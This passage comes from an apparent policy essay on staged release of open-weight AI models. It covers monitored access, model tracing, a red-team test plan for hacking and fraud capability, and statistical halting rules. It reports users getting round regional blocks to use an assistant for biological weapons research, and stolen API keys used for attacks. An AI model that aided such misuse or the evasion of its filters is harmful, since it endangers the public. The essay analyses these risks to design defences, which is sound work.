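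$$h < qH$$

Suppose the stage allows 20 successful frauds and an open release would lead to 5,000. The stage is then worthwhile if there is more than a one in 250 chance that it leads the developer to prevent the 5,000. The case for the stage is much weaker for biological weapons. One success during the stage could do as much damage as one after release, and the developer can't take back instructions that someone has already read. The developer would also learn little by waiting, because attempts are rare.

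A developer could therefore leave the data unrestricted for fraud and keep its filters for biology and chemistry. It could also limit how much each account generates, so that a fraudster can try out a script but can't run a scam centre. But once the developer recognises a fraud in progress, it would be wrong to let it continue in order to study it, so the developer will learn more about how schemes begin than about how they turn out.

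### Biological research that monitoring found

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 shows what monitoring can find about biological misuse, which would be reckless to study through an unrestricted experiment. It is one of seven kinds of harm in the report. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in all five of its biological cases.

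These are the working scientists described earlier, whom Anthropic doesn't accuse of meaning harm. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, one of them used Claude to develop an atlas of venom toxins and a system for optimising their characteristics. Another case involved proposed research affiliated with a military institute. Anthropic, quoted in McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, says some users got round its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research.

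Refusal rates and capability scores could not have shown that these people wanted help, or that they would go to such trouble to get it. But they were using Claude under Anthropic's safeguards, and none of the biological cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. So the cases can't show a developer considering an open release what the same scientists would do with a stronger model and no filter.

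Some experts oppose any public use of such models. Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times that only trusted researchers should have access to AI tools capable of this level of biological research. A developer that agreed would give up both the monitored public stage and the open release. That seems reasonable for the most dangerous biological abilities, because a developer can decide to keep the weights private without knowing how many people would misuse them. It would still have to decide whom to trust, which is especially hard in biology.

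### Who avoids a monitored service

People who fear being watched can stay away. Let $N$ be the number of people who want to misuse the model, $v$ the share of them willing to do it on a monitored service, and $d$ the share of those whom the developer detects. The number it finds is

$$O = N \cdot v \cdot d$$

Suppose the developer finds 40 fraudsters and believes that it detects half of those who use the service, which would mean 80 use it. The same records would fit a total of 160 interested fraudsters if half of them are willing to use the service, or 1,600 if only one in twenty is.

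Fraudsters who avoid the monitored stage probably also differ from those who take part in it. They may be more careful, or satisfied with an open-weight model they already have. If the developer has announced that it will publish the weights in three months, a patient criminal can wait. A firm release date helps businesses and honest researchers, but it makes the monitored stage less informative. Thinking Machines doesn't promise that its stages will end in open weights, which gives criminals a little less reason to wait.

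Other misusers access the service under someone else's name. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters stole an AI API key during one of their break-ins and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check at sign-up would have identified only the key's rightful owner. Stricter checks would probably reduce harm during the stage, but would also drive away more misusers and make the remaining ones less typical.

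A developer needs information from outside its own service to estimate how many people stay away. Banks and police forces see frauds regardless of which model the fraudster used, and researchers could interview convicted fraudsters about which tools they chose and why. These sources are slow, and victims rarely know which model wrote a message, but the information could help a developer judge whether $v$ is closer to a half or to one in twenty.

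### Tracing models after release

Once the weights are public, a developer can study the modified copies that people share. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to find out which original model a copy came from and what people have done to the copy since.

One way is to put a watermark in the model before release. Some watermarks depend on the software that chooses each word of the output, and anyone who runs the model can replace that software. A watermark for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights, for example as a pattern of tiny changes to their values or as an unusual response to a particular input. Fine-tuning may still remove it.

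Another method, model heritage inference, can work without a watermark. Researchers compare the weights of two models and test statistically whether the two were trained independently. They have used such methods to reconstruct family trees of models from the weights alone.

Suppose a developer traces 300 modified versions of its model on Hugging Face six months after release. Forty have had their refusals removed, and three are advertised for writing phishing pages. The developer now knows which changes unvetted members of the public wanted and how soon the first harmful version appeared.

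But the developer needs a copy of the modified weights to make the comparison. If a fraudster retrains the model at home and shares it with nobody, the developer has no copy, and the scam messages don't contain the weights. Download figures don't show what people do with a model. Even published models are hard to track. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face host so many models that they can struggle to find and remove those that break their rules.

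Tracing also comes too late to affect the release of the model being traced, but it can inform the release of the next one. If most of the harmful versions of the first model were made for phishing and hardly any for malware, the developer can recruit more fraud specialists to test its successor. This will work less well if the successor has abilities that attract a different kind of misuser.

Researchers could make tracing more useful by writing down forecasts while they have early access. A team might give a 60% chance that someone will publish a version of the model advertised for fraud within six months. After release, the developer can check whether this happened. Over many models, it would learn whether 60% forecasts come true about 60% of the time, which can't be worked out from the vague warnings about GPT-2.

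### A research-only stage for one model

Suppose a company has trained a model that writes text and code, and suspects the model is somewhat better at hacking than any open-weight model. The company sets aside twelve weeks for a research-only stage. The table gives a possible plan, with invented figures. Penetration testers are people companies pay to break into their networks.

| Question | Recipients | Test | Result that would halt release | What remains unknown |
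|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well can experts make it hack? | Three teams of machine-learning engineers and penetration testers, who hold the weights | Each team gets 400 hours and $100,000 of computing to retrain this model and the same again for the best existing open-weight model, then tries both on 20 practice networks with defenders on duty | In any team's test, the new model breaks into at least five more networks than the existing one | What attackers could do with tools that people build later |
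| Does it help beginners? | 300 people with no security training, using hosted copies | Half get the new model and half the existing one, both as modified by the experts, with two days to break into a practice network | The trial can't rule out a rise of ten percentage points in the success rate | How many beginners would want to try, and what they could learn in a year |
| Does it make scams cheaper? | Former fraud investigators and bank staff, each paired with a programmer, using hosted copies | Each pair gets 200 hours per model to run mock scams on volunteers who have agreed to be deceived, with refusals left in place | The new model cuts the staff time needed per victim by more than half | How many fraudsters would switch to it, and whether real victims would pay |
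| Who could run it? | Hobby programmers, working on the company's premises | Two weeks to shrink the model until it runs on a $2,000 computer | The small version breaks into at least five more practice networks than any model that already runs on such a computer | How much further the public could shrink it |

The beginners' trial starts after the experts have finished because beginners can soon download what experts build. The comparison group gets the experts' best version of the existing model, so that researchers don't credit the new model with gains that came from the experts' work.

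The fraud specialists leave the refusals in place because the dating-app studio and the scam centres described earlier mostly did not need to remove them. The specialists also measure staff time, which matters more to a scam centre than slightly more persuasive messages.

The company fixes the limits on time and money before anyone starts. Otherwise a team might lose interest and stop after a week, and readers would take its failure as seriously as one that followed months of work. The teams should also record their results at intervals, for example after 100, 200 and 300 hours. If the model was still improving when time ran out, the final result is weak evidence of what an attacker with more time could do.

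Each research team could file its plan with an outside body before receiving the model, then submit a full log at the end, even if it found nothing. The company would make the final payment once the log arrived, regardless of the results. This would remove most of the usual incentive to leave out failures. A team could still write a careless log, so the outside body should be free to question the people who did the work.

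### Setting the halting rule

Under the rule for the beginners' trial, the developer halts the release if the trial can't rule out a large increase. If the rule instead halted the release only when the trial proved an increase, a developer could pass by running a trial too small to detect one.

Suppose 10% of beginners succeed with either model. With $n$ people in each group, the margin of error for the difference at 95% confidence is about

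$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{n}}$$

With 50 people in each group, the margin of error is nearly 12 percentage points, so even identical results couldn't rule out a ten-point rise. With 150 in each group, the margin is just under seven points. If the new model doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, the smaller trial would also fail to detect the increase about seven times in ten. A company that stopped a release only when a trial proved harm would therefore usually release that model.

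With 150 people in each group, the stricter rule would wrongly halt a model that made no difference about 18% of the time. The company could reduce this to about 3% by allowing one repeat with new participants. The repeat would also raise the chance of passing a model that increased the success rate by ten points, from about 2.5% to about 5%. The company must decide on the repeat in advance, because if it can keep running trials until it likes the result, a dangerous model will eventually pass.

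Only the expert teams receive copies of the weights. The beginners and fraud specialists can run their tests on hosted copies, so the company can include a wide range of people without sending them the weights. With four people in each expert team and the 1% risk per person assumed earlier, the chance of a leak is about 11%. It would be about 96% if all of the roughly 330 participants received the weights.

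None of these tests measures how many people want to break into a network or run a scam. To estimate that, the company would still need monitored public access, and it would still be uncertain about who stays away.

### What developers say would permit a release

A test result has little effect if the company can decide afterwards what it means. Thinking Machines says that each stage should widen access only when the evidence supports it. But it hasn't settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, which changes in capability or accessibility should pause progress, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. The company plans to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Until it does, outsiders know the possible stages but can't tell which results would keep a model from advancing. OpenAI was more specific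 about gpt-oss, which it tested against a named danger level, though it kept some of its thresholds private.

Özcan and colleagues argue that openness should depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, not on precedent or commercial pressure. Read strictly, this would keep the weights private wherever evidence is missing, much as an unclear result in the beginners' trial halts a release. But some evidence will always be missing, because no stage can show how many people would misuse the model once nobody was watching. A developer held to this strict standard could never release anything. A workable rule has to specify which harms it covers and how strong the evidence must be for each. It could reasonably require much stronger evidence for biological weapons than for spam.

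### Delay and rival models

Other developers would keep releasing models while this evidence was being gathered. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Twelve weeks of research followed by eight weeks of monitored public access would take about four and a half months. By Mozilla's estimate, that is long enough for open-weight models to catch up with even a model as good as the best closed ones. They would probably catch up much sooner with a model only slightly ahead of existing open weights.

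If a comparable open-weight model appears in the tenth week, holding back the new one protects people less. The company should then repeat its most important comparisons against the rival, and publish both sets of results so that the changed baseline doesn't hide a rise in total risk. The earlier work is still partly useful, because defenders now face a model with similar abilities and can use what the testers learned.

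The company could save eight weeks by opening the hosted model to the public while the researchers are still testing it, and could withdraw the model if they find something alarming. This would be a bad idea if early tests suggest the model is unusually good at biology or hacking, since an attacker could do serious harm before the company withdrew it.

Delaying a release can also make it safer because, as Thinking Machines points out, a model may become less risky as the world around it changes. If the expert teams broke into the practice networks through flaws that software companies can fix, a few months' delay could give people time to install the patches. Delay gives less protection against romance scams, which don't depend on software flaws.
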